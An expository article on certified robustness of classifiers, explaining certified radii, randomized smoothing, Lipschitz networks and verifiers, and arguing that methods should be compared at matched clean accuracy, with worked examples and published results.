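# Comparing certified robustness methods at matched clean accuracy

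## Certified radii and how they are reported

Certified robustness is an area of machine learning that studies classifiers with a mathematical guarantee. For a given input, the guarantee specifies a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Researchers want this guarantee because a neural network may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after changes to the pixels that a person cannot see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to two groups working independently, Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

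Researchers rank certification methods by the size of the distances they guarantee. They also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, because almost every method can reach larger distances by classifying unaltered inputs less accurately. Comparing distances alone can therefore be misleading.

### Measuring a perturbation

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. Three norms are common in this field. Suppose an image has only three pixels, and a perturbation adds 3 to the first, subtracts 4 from the second and leaves the third unchanged.

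- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which is why distances such as 8/255 appear so often. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every pixel to change by up to eight brightness levels at once. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on the rescaled images is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

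Distances in different norms are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. A perturbation that moves all of them by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, about 0.03, but an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 · √3072, about 1.74. An ℓ2 guarantee must therefore reach about 1.74 to cover every attack within that ℓ∞ limit. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the attacks to guard against had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which allowed ℓ2 norms of up to roughly 0.19 to 0.26, so guarantees at ℓ2 distances of 0.05 and 0.15 did not fully cover them.

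### Surviving attacks and being certified

The obvious way to test a classifier is to attack it by searching, usually with the network's gradients as a guide, for a perturbation within some size limit that changes the prediction. If the search fails, either no such perturbation exists or the search was too weak to find one, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" illustrates the danger. It combines predictions from several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions and from several layers of the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 62% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had made the gradients nearly useless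 to the attack. They replaced the combining step with a plain average, computed perturbations against that easier model while averaging over the randomness, and applied those perturbations to the original defence. Its accuracy on their 100 test images fell to 11% at the same perturbation limit.

A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those that no existing attack would find. It gives a lower bound on a classifier's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. Brau and colleagues note that robustness and ease of certification do not imply each other. A network may resist every perturbation in practice with no way to prove that it does. A linear classifier is easy to certify, since a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

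### From one radius to a curve

The certified radius of an input is a distance, in a stated norm, within which the classifier's prediction provably does not change. If f is the classifier and R(x) is the certified radius of input x, then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R(x). The true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction may be larger than the method can prove, so a small certified radius can come from either a fragile classifier or a loose proof.

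A certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be as stable as a correct one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class, with the same confidence, for every possible input. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. They add that an adversarial example can also have a certified radius, so a certificate does not reveal whether somebody has already tampered with the input. This is a serious limitation once a system is in use, when nobody knows the correct label. On a test set, the experimenter has the labels and can exclude predictions that are stable but wrong.

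The standard measure does exactly that. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r:

CA(r) = (number of test inputs with f(x) = y and R(x) ≥ r) / (number of test inputs),

where y is the correct label. Plotting CA(r) against r gives the certified accuracy curve. Ten imaginary inputs, two of them misclassified, are enough to build one by hand.

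| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Certified radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

At r = 0 every correctly labelled input counts, so the curve starts at 80%. At r = 0.25, inputs A and B drop out because their radii are too small, and D and H never counted, which leaves six. Repeating the count at larger radii gives the rest of the curve.

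| r | Inputs that count | Certified accuracy | Share with radius ≥ r, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, E, F, G, I, J | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | C, E, F, G, I, J | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | E, F, G, I, J | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | G, I, J | 30% | 40% |
| 1.0 | I, J | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | none | 0% | 0% |

The full curve is a step function that drops ten points just after the radius of each correctly labelled input. It never rises, because an input with a radius of at least 0.5 also has a radius of at least 0.25. Input H has the third-largest radius of the ten but is misclassified, so it counts only in the last column, which measures stability regardless of correctness. For an exact certificate, the curve's height at r = 0 is the clean accuracy, because a perturbation of size zero leaves the input unchanged.

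Published tables usually give a few points on the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 85.0% and certified accuracies of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. At the largest radius, about 0.42, roughly half of the network's correct predictions are still certified. For ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so those two certified accuracies are points on different curves.

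### Three families of certificates

**Lipschitz networks.** A Lipschitz network is built so that its outputs can change only by a known multiple of the change in its input. That multiple, L, is the Lipschitz constant. The network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A perturbation of ℓ2 size d moves the whole list of scores by at most L·d, again in ℓ2. In the worst case, this movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, L·d/√2 each, and the margin shrinks by √2·L·d. The answer is therefore safe up to

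radius = margin / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and top two scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass (an ordinary evaluation of the network).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to certify large networks. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound on L for the whole network, but often a very loose one. On a network with ordinary training, they estimated that their bound was about 40 times the true constant, which makes the certified radius about 40 times smaller than the true constant would give. Later methods keep the constant of every layer at 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and train the network to produce wide margins.

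A wide margin guarantees little unless L is also small. At one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 in an ordinary network, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. The formula also depends on a program computing L correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check by Tobler and colleagues that exposed flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

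**Randomized smoothing.** This method wraps an existing classifier, the base classifier, in a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. If p_A is the vote share of the winning class over all possible noise, Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

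radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), for p_A above one half.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to z. A share of 50% corresponds to a z of 0, about 84% to 1 and about 97.7% to 2. With σ = 0.5, those vote shares give certified radii of 0, about 0.5 and about 1.0.

The proof considers the worst case among all base classifiers that give the winning class a vote share of p_A, which is the one whose share falls fastest as the input moves. This classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. After a move of size d, its vote share for the winning class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly when d is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). No other base classifier can do worse, so this radius holds for all of them.

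The guarantee and the relevant clean accuracy both apply to the vote, not to the base classifier. In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method uses a cautious estimate from random samples. The resulting certificate is therefore probabilistic, with a small, stated chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

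Smoothing works with networks of any size because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. When *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) surveyed the field, smoothing scaled to large ImageNet models, but verification of general networks did not. Lipschitz networks have since reached that scale too, with LipNeXt models of up to two billion parameters.

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input and a chosen radius, and tries to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer. It returns "proved", "refuted" (with a perturbation that does change the answer) or "unknown". One leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 international verification competition. It computes bounds on each layer's outputs that hold for all the allowed perturbations. If the bounds keep the correct class's score above every other score, the proof is complete. If they are too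 loose, the program splits the problem into smaller cases, for instance by whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each separately.

The splitting can go on for a very long time, so every query has a time limit, and a query can run for many minutes without producing an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for certification. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out. One network had a clean accuracy of 83.54% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Another, trained for a radius of 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

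Lipschitz networks and smoothing compute the certified radius, whereas a verifier tests a radius chosen in advance. A proof at 2/255 does not show whether the prediction would also hold at 3/255, so each round of queries yields only one point on the certified accuracy curve.

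## Why a larger radius can come from a worse classifier

The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe has an infinite certified radius for every input, but it is useless. Useful classifiers can gradually become more like it.

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between certified radii for one class and accuracy on the other in two-class problems such as spam filtering. Only spam needs certificates, because only spammers have a reason to disguise their messages. The classifier computes a score and labels a message spam when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold moves every detected spam message further from the decision boundary, so the certified radii grow, but more legitimate messages are misclassified as spam. In the limit, every message is classified as spam,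 so the radii are infinite and the accuracy on legitimate email is zero.

A worse classifier can have higher certified accuracy at a large radius, even though certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant classifier has a clean accuracy of 10% and a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists a smoothed network with a clean accuracy of 51.5% whose certified accuracy is 9.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 and 2.3% at 2.5. Ranking the two by certified accuracy at either radius alone would put the constant classifier first.

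Most certification methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for larger radii. Changing it shifts the whole certified accuracy curve, so when two published curves come from different settings, the gap between them may reflect the settings rather than the methods. This is the argument for comparing methods at equal clean accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose that each input is a single number x. Inputs of class 1 follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Inputs of class 2 follow the same distribution with mean −μ. The classifier answers "class 1" when x + τ is positive, so its decision boundary lies at −τ. A correctly labelled class 1 input lies at a distance of x + τ from the boundary, and this distance is its certified radius. As with spam, only class 1 needs certificates. Two formulas describe the classifier, with Φ again the share of a standard normal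 distribution below a given point:

- Class 1 certified accuracy at radius r is the share of class 1 inputs with x + τ ≥ r, which equals Φ(μ + τ − r).
- Class 2 clean accuracy is the share of class 2 inputs with x + τ ≤ 0, which equals Φ(μ − τ).

We can think of x as a score that a method extracts from an image. Then μ measures how well the method separates the classes, and τ is its trade-off setting. Increasing μ improves both accuracies, while increasing τ improves the first but lowers the second.

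| Method | Setting | Class 1 certified accuracy at r = 1 | Class 2 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (μ = 1) | τ = 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Stronger (μ = 1) | τ = 1 | 84% | 50% |
| Weaker (μ = 0.8) | τ = 0 | 42% | 79% |
| Weaker (μ = 0.8) | τ = 1 | 79% | 42% |

Moving τ from 0 to 1 raises the stronger method's certified accuracy from 50% to 84%, although the method separates the classes no better than before. At τ = 0, the weaker method's certified accuracy is 42%, below the stronger method's 50%. Moving only the weaker method to τ = 1 raises its certified accuracy to 79% and makes it look like the better method.

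With equal thresholds, the class 2 accuracies still differ slightly, at 79% and 84%. Setting the weaker method's τ to −0.2 raises its class 2 accuracy to 84% but lowers its certified accuracy at r = 1 to 34%. In general, fixing class 2 accuracy at Φ(z) forces τ = μ − z, which makes class 1 certified accuracy Φ(2μ − z − r). This expression does not depend on τ, so the method with the larger μ has higher class 1 certified accuracy at every radius.

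A comparison at r = 2 alone still favours the worse classifier when certified accuracy includes class 2. Averaged over both classes, certified accuracy is ½Φ(μ + τ − r) + ½Φ(μ − τ − r). For the stronger method, moving τ from 0 to 1 lowers clean accuracy from 84% to 74% and certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 69% to 62%. The change makes no difference at r = 1, where the two curves cross, and raises certified accuracy at r = 2 from 16% to 26%.

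### Trade-off settings in real methods

In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ usually controls the trade-off. An input has a certified radius of at least r when the winning class has a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ). For a radius of 0.5, the winner needs about 98% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0. More noise lowers the vote share needed for a given radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, from Sun and colleagues for one training method, which simply adds Gaussian noise to the training images.

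| Noise level | r = 0 (clean) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

If the first two rows were labeled as two different methods, a reader who looked only at r = 1 would see certified accuracy rise from 0 to 23.7%. The zero is partly a sampling limit, because 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 17 points and raises certified accuracy at r = 1 by a tenth of a point. The benefit appears only at r = 1.5 and beyond.

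These shifts are large compared with the differences between methods. Sun and colleagues also list six more elaborate training methods. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the seven methods' certified accuracies range from 45.7% to 50.5%, a spread of about five points. Changing only the noise level changes the simplest method's certified accuracy by 13.5 points at the same radius.

Researchers have usually compared smoothing methods at the same noise level, but clean accuracy still varies between methods. At σ = 0.5, the seven methods have clean accuracies from 59.3% to 68.7%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli et al., 2023) objects to the practice for this reason and proposes comparing methods at the same clean accuracy instead.

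Smoothing methods often have a second trade-off setting in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Consistency training, for example, adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) varies the weight of this penalty on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with σ fixed at 1.0. Raising the weight from 1 to 20 lowers clean accuracy from 96.0% to 93.0% and raises certified accuracy at r = 2.5 from 16.2% to 23.4%. At a weight of 25, both fall sharply, to 73.2% and 14.5%. Such a setting therefore trades one accuracy for the other only within a certain range, and a badly chosen value can lower both.

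For Lipschitz networks, the setting is often a temperature, a number t that multiplies the network's scores inside the loss. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) explains its effect with an approximation. Let a two-class network have the score f(x), and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. When t is small, a standard loss is close to

log 2 − t · y · f(x) / 2.

Minimising this expression over the training set means maximising the average of y · f(x), which is the margin, counted as negative for wrong answers. Widening the margin of an easy image then counts as much as correcting a mistake on a hard one, so training favours large radii. When t is large, an image with even a modest correct margin has almost no loss, so training concentrates on the mistakes. *LipSSD* (2026) applies the same setting to networks that locate objects in photographs, and also finds that small values produce less accurate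 but more robust networks.

In one example of the third kind of method, training networks for a verifier, the trade-off setting reverses a published comparison. Many such methods use interval bound propagation, which quickly bounds the network's scores by tracking an interval of possible values for each pixel and neuron. Training minimises κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the loss computed from the worst-case scores, so κ is the trade-off setting.

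*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) introduces ACERT, which adapts the size of the intervals to each training image, and compares it with FastIBP, an existing method of this kind. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Method | κ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.8% | 23.7% |
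| ACERT | 0 | 62.2% | 26.6% |

With both methods at κ = 0, the certified accuracy of FastIBP, the older method, is more than eight points higher than ACERT's. After the adjustment that raises FastIBP's clean accuracy to match ACERT's, its certified accuracy is about three points lower. FastIBP still ends up with 0.6 points more clean accuracy than ACERT, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Linear interpolation between FastIBP's two operating points (pairs of clean and certified accuracy) gives it a certified accuracy of roughly 24.2% at ACERT's clean accuracy.

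Nurlanov and colleagues raise the concern that reported progress may sometimes be movement along the same trade-off curve. The way researchers choose settings makes this plausible. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that some papers tuned their settings for certified accuracy alone, others tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most did not disclose what they tuned for.

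*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that there may be no fundamental conflict between accuracy, robustness and ease of certification. This could well be right, but the case for matching holds either way, because existing methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and that is enough to confound a comparison. In the worked example, going from μ = 0.8 to μ = 1 improves both accuracies. Matching can detect this kind of progress and separate it from a change in τ.

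### When matching is unnecessary or impossible

If one classifier's certified accuracy curve lies above another's at every radius, including zero, choosing between them requires no matching. The first classifies more inputs correctly and certifies more correct predictions at any radius. Such cases are uncommon. Sun and colleagues surveyed thirteen papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, and only three improved certified accuracy at all radii.

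Even then, the result compares two trained classifiers and not necessarily the methods behind them, because the lower curve may come from a poorly tuned model. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several older methods and often obtained models that beat the published versions on both clean and certified accuracy.

Two methods can't be matched on clean accuracy if their ranges don't overlap, for example if one can reach 80% to 90% and the other 45% to 60%. Extrapolating either curve would only hide the problem. If the first method also has higher certified accuracy, it is better on both measures. Otherwise the choice depends on how much clean accuracy a user will give up for higher certified accuracy, so the comparison should show both numbers.

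More often, the two methods' ranges of clean accuracy partly overlap. Nurlanov and colleagues found that ACERT could come close to the clean accuracy of an ordinary network while still certifying some inputs, whereas FastIBP did not reach that accuracy at any κ value they tried. The two methods can be compared at 62% clean accuracy, but FastIBP has no model to compare near the top of ACERT's range. This gap is itself a finding, because a user who needs the higher accuracy can only choose ACERT.

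### Why dividing by clean accuracy does not help

Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy, instead of adjusting the settings to match clean accuracy, can favor a classifier that is worse on both measures. The ratio is the share of correct answers that are also certified. Suppose classifier A labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly and certifies 40 of those, while classifier B labels 60 correctly and certifies 36. B has the higher ratio, 60% to A's 50%, even though it has fewer correct answers and fewer certified ones.

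The ratio is misleading because errors can raise it. If A started to mislabel 20 of the inputs that it classifies correctly but cannot certify, its ratio would rise from 40/80 to 40/60, or 67%, with no new certificates. Inputs near the decision boundary are the hardest to certify and the easiest to misclassify, so a setting that misclassifies more of them tends to raise the ratio. A constant classifier scores 100% at every radius because no perturbation can change its output.

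The same effect appears in real networks at the three noise levels. At r = 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 50.0% to 45.7% to 36.5% as σ rises, but the ratio increases from 62% to 67% to 71%. Anyone choosing by the ratio would therefore pick the network with the fewest certified images at that radius.

A ratio can still be informative when it is reported with the number it came from. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies models that predict quantities instead of classes, reports both conditional and absolute accuracy. For networks that label every pixel of an image, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines a "stability" measure that is independent of accuracy and plots it with a measure of accuracy.

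Research on natural changes in data, such as new photographs collected differently from the training set, offers a better correction. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) estimates how accurate a standard model with a given accuracy on the old data would be on the new data. A model's "effective robustness" is the amount by which its accuracy on the new data exceeds this estimate. Like matching, this compares models of the same standard accuracy. It too can mislead when used alone, because a model can exceed the estimate for its standard accuracy even if the intervention meant to make it more robust did not improve its accuracy on the new data. The paper therefore also measures how much the intervention changes accuracy on the new data.

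### Clean accuracy as an outcome

A more serious objection is that users want accurate classifiers, but matching treats clean accuracy as something to control for, like an age difference between two groups in a medical trial. If a new method is more accurate on ordinary inputs, holding clean accuracy equal seems to discard part of what it achieved.

Losing clean accuracy matters in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 models trained to withstand attacks, though without certificates. Their average clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary model, depending on the benchmark, and 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of two points as an insurance premium, while a loss of ten could make a model unusable. He reports clean accuracy and robustness separately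 because he thinks no single number should replace them.

This is a good reason to report clean accuracy, but it does not justify comparing radii at different clean accuracies. A method that is more accurate on ordinary inputs keeps its advantage under matching, because it can trade the extra accuracy for larger radii. The matched level can represent a user's requirement, such as 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the comparison then shows which method is most robust at that level. Nurlanov and colleagues compared two methods at that level and found that ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the largest radius considered and FastIBP's was 9%, with misclassified images counted as zero.

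One can also fix certified accuracy and compare clean accuracy, and the stronger method in the worked example wins again. Suppose that both methods must certify 50% of class 1 at r = 1. The stronger method does so at τ = 0, where its class 2 accuracy is 84%. The weaker one needs τ = 0.2, where its class 2 accuracy is 73%.

In that example, a single number, μ, describes each method, so the same method wins whichever quantity is fixed and at whatever level. Among real methods, one may be better at 80% clean accuracy and another at 60%, so the winner can depend on the level chosen. Kaulen and colleagues decline to say whether clean or certified accuracy should take priority, and recommend comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs. Matching at one level shows which method is better only for users who need roughly that level of accuracy.

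## Balancing the two classes of a binary problem

Moving the threshold of a two-class classifier changes both its certified radii and the clean accuracy of each class, so researchers need a rule for setting the threshold before they compare methods. One such rule is class balancing, which sets the threshold so that both classes have the same clean accuracy.

### Certificates for one class only

Spam filtering is one case of what Pfrommer and colleagues call the asymmetric robustness certification problem, in which only one class needs certificates. Their other examples include detecting malware, insurance fraud, hate speech and social media bots. They call the class that needs certificates the sensitive class, or class 1.

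As in the earlier worked example, the classifier answers "class 1" when its score, now written g(x), plus the threshold setting τ is positive. Three quantities describe its performance:

- α₁(τ) is the clean accuracy on class 1.
- α₂(τ) is the clean accuracy on class 2.
- Γ(r, τ) is the certified accuracy on class 1 at radius r.

Γ(0, τ) equals α₁(τ). Because Γ depends on two numbers, its graph is a surface instead of a curve.

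In an example with ten imaginary files, the five malicious files have scores g(x) of 1.6, 1.0, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.7, and the five harmless ones have scores of −0.3, −0.4, −0.9, −1.4 and −2.0. If the score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, a detected malicious file has a certified radius of g(x) + τ.

| τ | Malicious files detected, α₁ | Harmless files cleared, α₂ | α₁ − α₂ | Γ at r = 0.75 |
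|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | −40 points | 40% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% | −20 points | 40% |
| 0.35 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 60% | +40 points | 60% |

The second and third columns contain the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious files detected, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless files flagged by mistake, as the threshold changes. Here TPR is α₁ and FPR is 1 − α₂. The ROC curve is therefore the edge of the surface at r = 0, and every larger radius gives a similar curve with certified detections in place of ordinary ones. Pfrommer and colleagues also make this comparison, and they plot the surface against α₁ − α₂ instead of τ.

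The balanced threshold, τ*, is the value of τ at which α₁ = α₂. Raising τ can only increase α₁ and decrease α₂, so the two accuracies meet at some point. In the table they meet at τ = 0.35. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, τ* is zero by symmetry.

Pfrommer and colleagues could compute the whole surface for their own classifier, but doing so for most other methods would have taken too much computing time. They therefore compared all methods on a single slice, the curve Γ(r, τ*).

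### Finding the balanced threshold

When a classifier gives direct access to its score g(x), Pfrommer and colleagues compute the ROC curve and choose the threshold τ that minimises |TPR − (1 − FPR)|, the gap between the two classes' clean accuracies. Each image needs to be scored only once, because changing τ does not change g(x).

The certificates of a Lipschitz network are just as easy to update. Brau and colleagues write the two-class case with a single score, the difference between the scores of the two classes. If this difference changes by at most L per unit of distance, a class 1 prediction has a certified radius of

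radius = (g(x) + τ) / L.

Raising the threshold from 0 to τ adds τ/L to the radius of every class 1 prediction and subtracts the same amount from every class 2 prediction. One network evaluation per image is enough to draw the whole surface.

The classifier that Pfrommer and colleagues propose, a feature-convex network, has a score that is a convex function of some features of the image. The graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangent planes. If the score at x is positive, the tangent plane at x shows how far one can move before the score could possibly reach zero. Take g(x) = x² − 1 for a single number x. At x = 2 the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the score stays positive for at least 3/4 of a unit. The true distance to the boundary, which lies at x = 1, is one unit. With τ = 0.5 the guaranteed distance grows to 3.5/4, or about 0.88. The general formula is

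radius = (g(φ(x)) + τ) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖).

Here φ is the step that computes the features, Lip(φ) is the largest factor by which φ can stretch a distance, and ‖∇g‖ is the steepness of the score, measured in the dual of the chosen norm. A threshold shift adds more to the radius where the score is flatter, so the gain varies between images, but calculating it doesn't require running the network again. The argument works only for class 1, because a tangent plane bounds a convex function from below but not from above, so we cannot use it to show that a negative score stays negative.

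Randomized smoothing is harder to balance. Pfrommer and colleagues shift the threshold of the base classifier, which changes its prediction on some of the noisy copies of an image. The number of predictions that change depends on how the copies' scores are spread, and no simple formula predicts the effect on the vote. They therefore find the threshold by bisection. At each step, they run the smoothed classifier on the test set, move the threshold in the direction that should narrow the gap between the two classes' accuracies, and halve the search range. They stop when the accuracies differ by less than 1%.

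### Shifting the vote instead

A more direct way to balance a smoothed classifier is to change the vote share that class 1 needs to win, leaving the base classifier unchanged. Let p be the share of noisy copies of the input that the base classifier assigns to class 1. The smoothed classifier predicts class 1 when p exceeds a threshold t, which is 0.5 in ordinary majority voting.

The certificate follows from the worst case in the proof by Cohen and colleagues. After a move of ℓ2 size d, the vote share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In other words, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which makes it a Lipschitz score. The answer remains "class 1" as long as Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ is above Φ⁻¹(t), so

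radius = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. The table shows its effect at σ = 0.5.

| Vote share for class 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 40% | class 2 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to every class 1 radius. To balance the classes, a researcher can estimate p once for each image in a tuning set and then use those estimates to choose t, without rerunning the network for each value.

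For a linear base classifier, shifting the classifier's own threshold has the same effect as shifting the vote threshold. If the classifier's score is w·x + b, the vote share p satisfies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = (w·x + b)/‖w‖, so adding τ to the score adds τ/‖w‖ to σ · Φ⁻¹(p) for every image. For other base classifiers, the two shifts can rank images differently, so they may give different certified accuracies even when both balance the classes.

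Moving a vote threshold can change certified radii greatly. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors by voting over copies of a file with bytes deleted at random. The radius counts the bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. When each byte had a 99.5% chance of deletion, the median radius was 137 bytes at 96.5% clean accuracy. Changing the vote threshold raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

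By their formula, if every copy of a malicious file is classified as malicious, the radius is log t / log 0.995, rounded down. Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore raises this radius from 138 bytes to 597. It also reduces the largest possible radius for a harmless file from 138 bytes to 10. This tradeoff is sensible because nobody needs certificates for harmless files in this application. But the choice of t alone could produce a fourfold difference in median radius between two papers that both report a clean accuracy of 96.5%.

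Delattre and colleagues use a much lower threshold in a filter for unsafe combinations of text and images, flagging a combination as unsafe when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 0.0046%. At this threshold t, −Φ⁻¹(t) is about 3.9, so with σ = 1 every flagged image gains 3.9 in ℓ2 radius compared with majority voting. They describe the guarantee as conservative, because an attacker must push the share of "unsafe" votes below this tiny threshold to get past the filter.

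The low threshold also makes it easy to flag harmless inputs. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence, so four "unsafe" votes are enough to flag an input. Their main test used 400 combinations that the underlying model had labelled unsafe, so its certified accuracies do not measure false alarms. They checked that noise alone did not make the model answer "unsafe", but a filter's false alarm rate depends on the harmless inputs it receives in use.

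### What the 2023 comparison found

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their classifier on four two-class problems:

- handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST;
- T-shirts and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing;
- cats and dogs from CIFAR-10;
- malware from Malimg, which stores each program as a 512 × 512 greyscale image with one byte per pixel.

Licences generally prevent researchers from distributing harmless commercial programs, so both classes in the Malimg test are malware. One class is a single family, Allaple.A. The other, which serves as the class to certify, is an equally large sample from 24 other families. The test therefore measures how well a method separates malware families, which may be easier or harder than telling malware from ordinary software.

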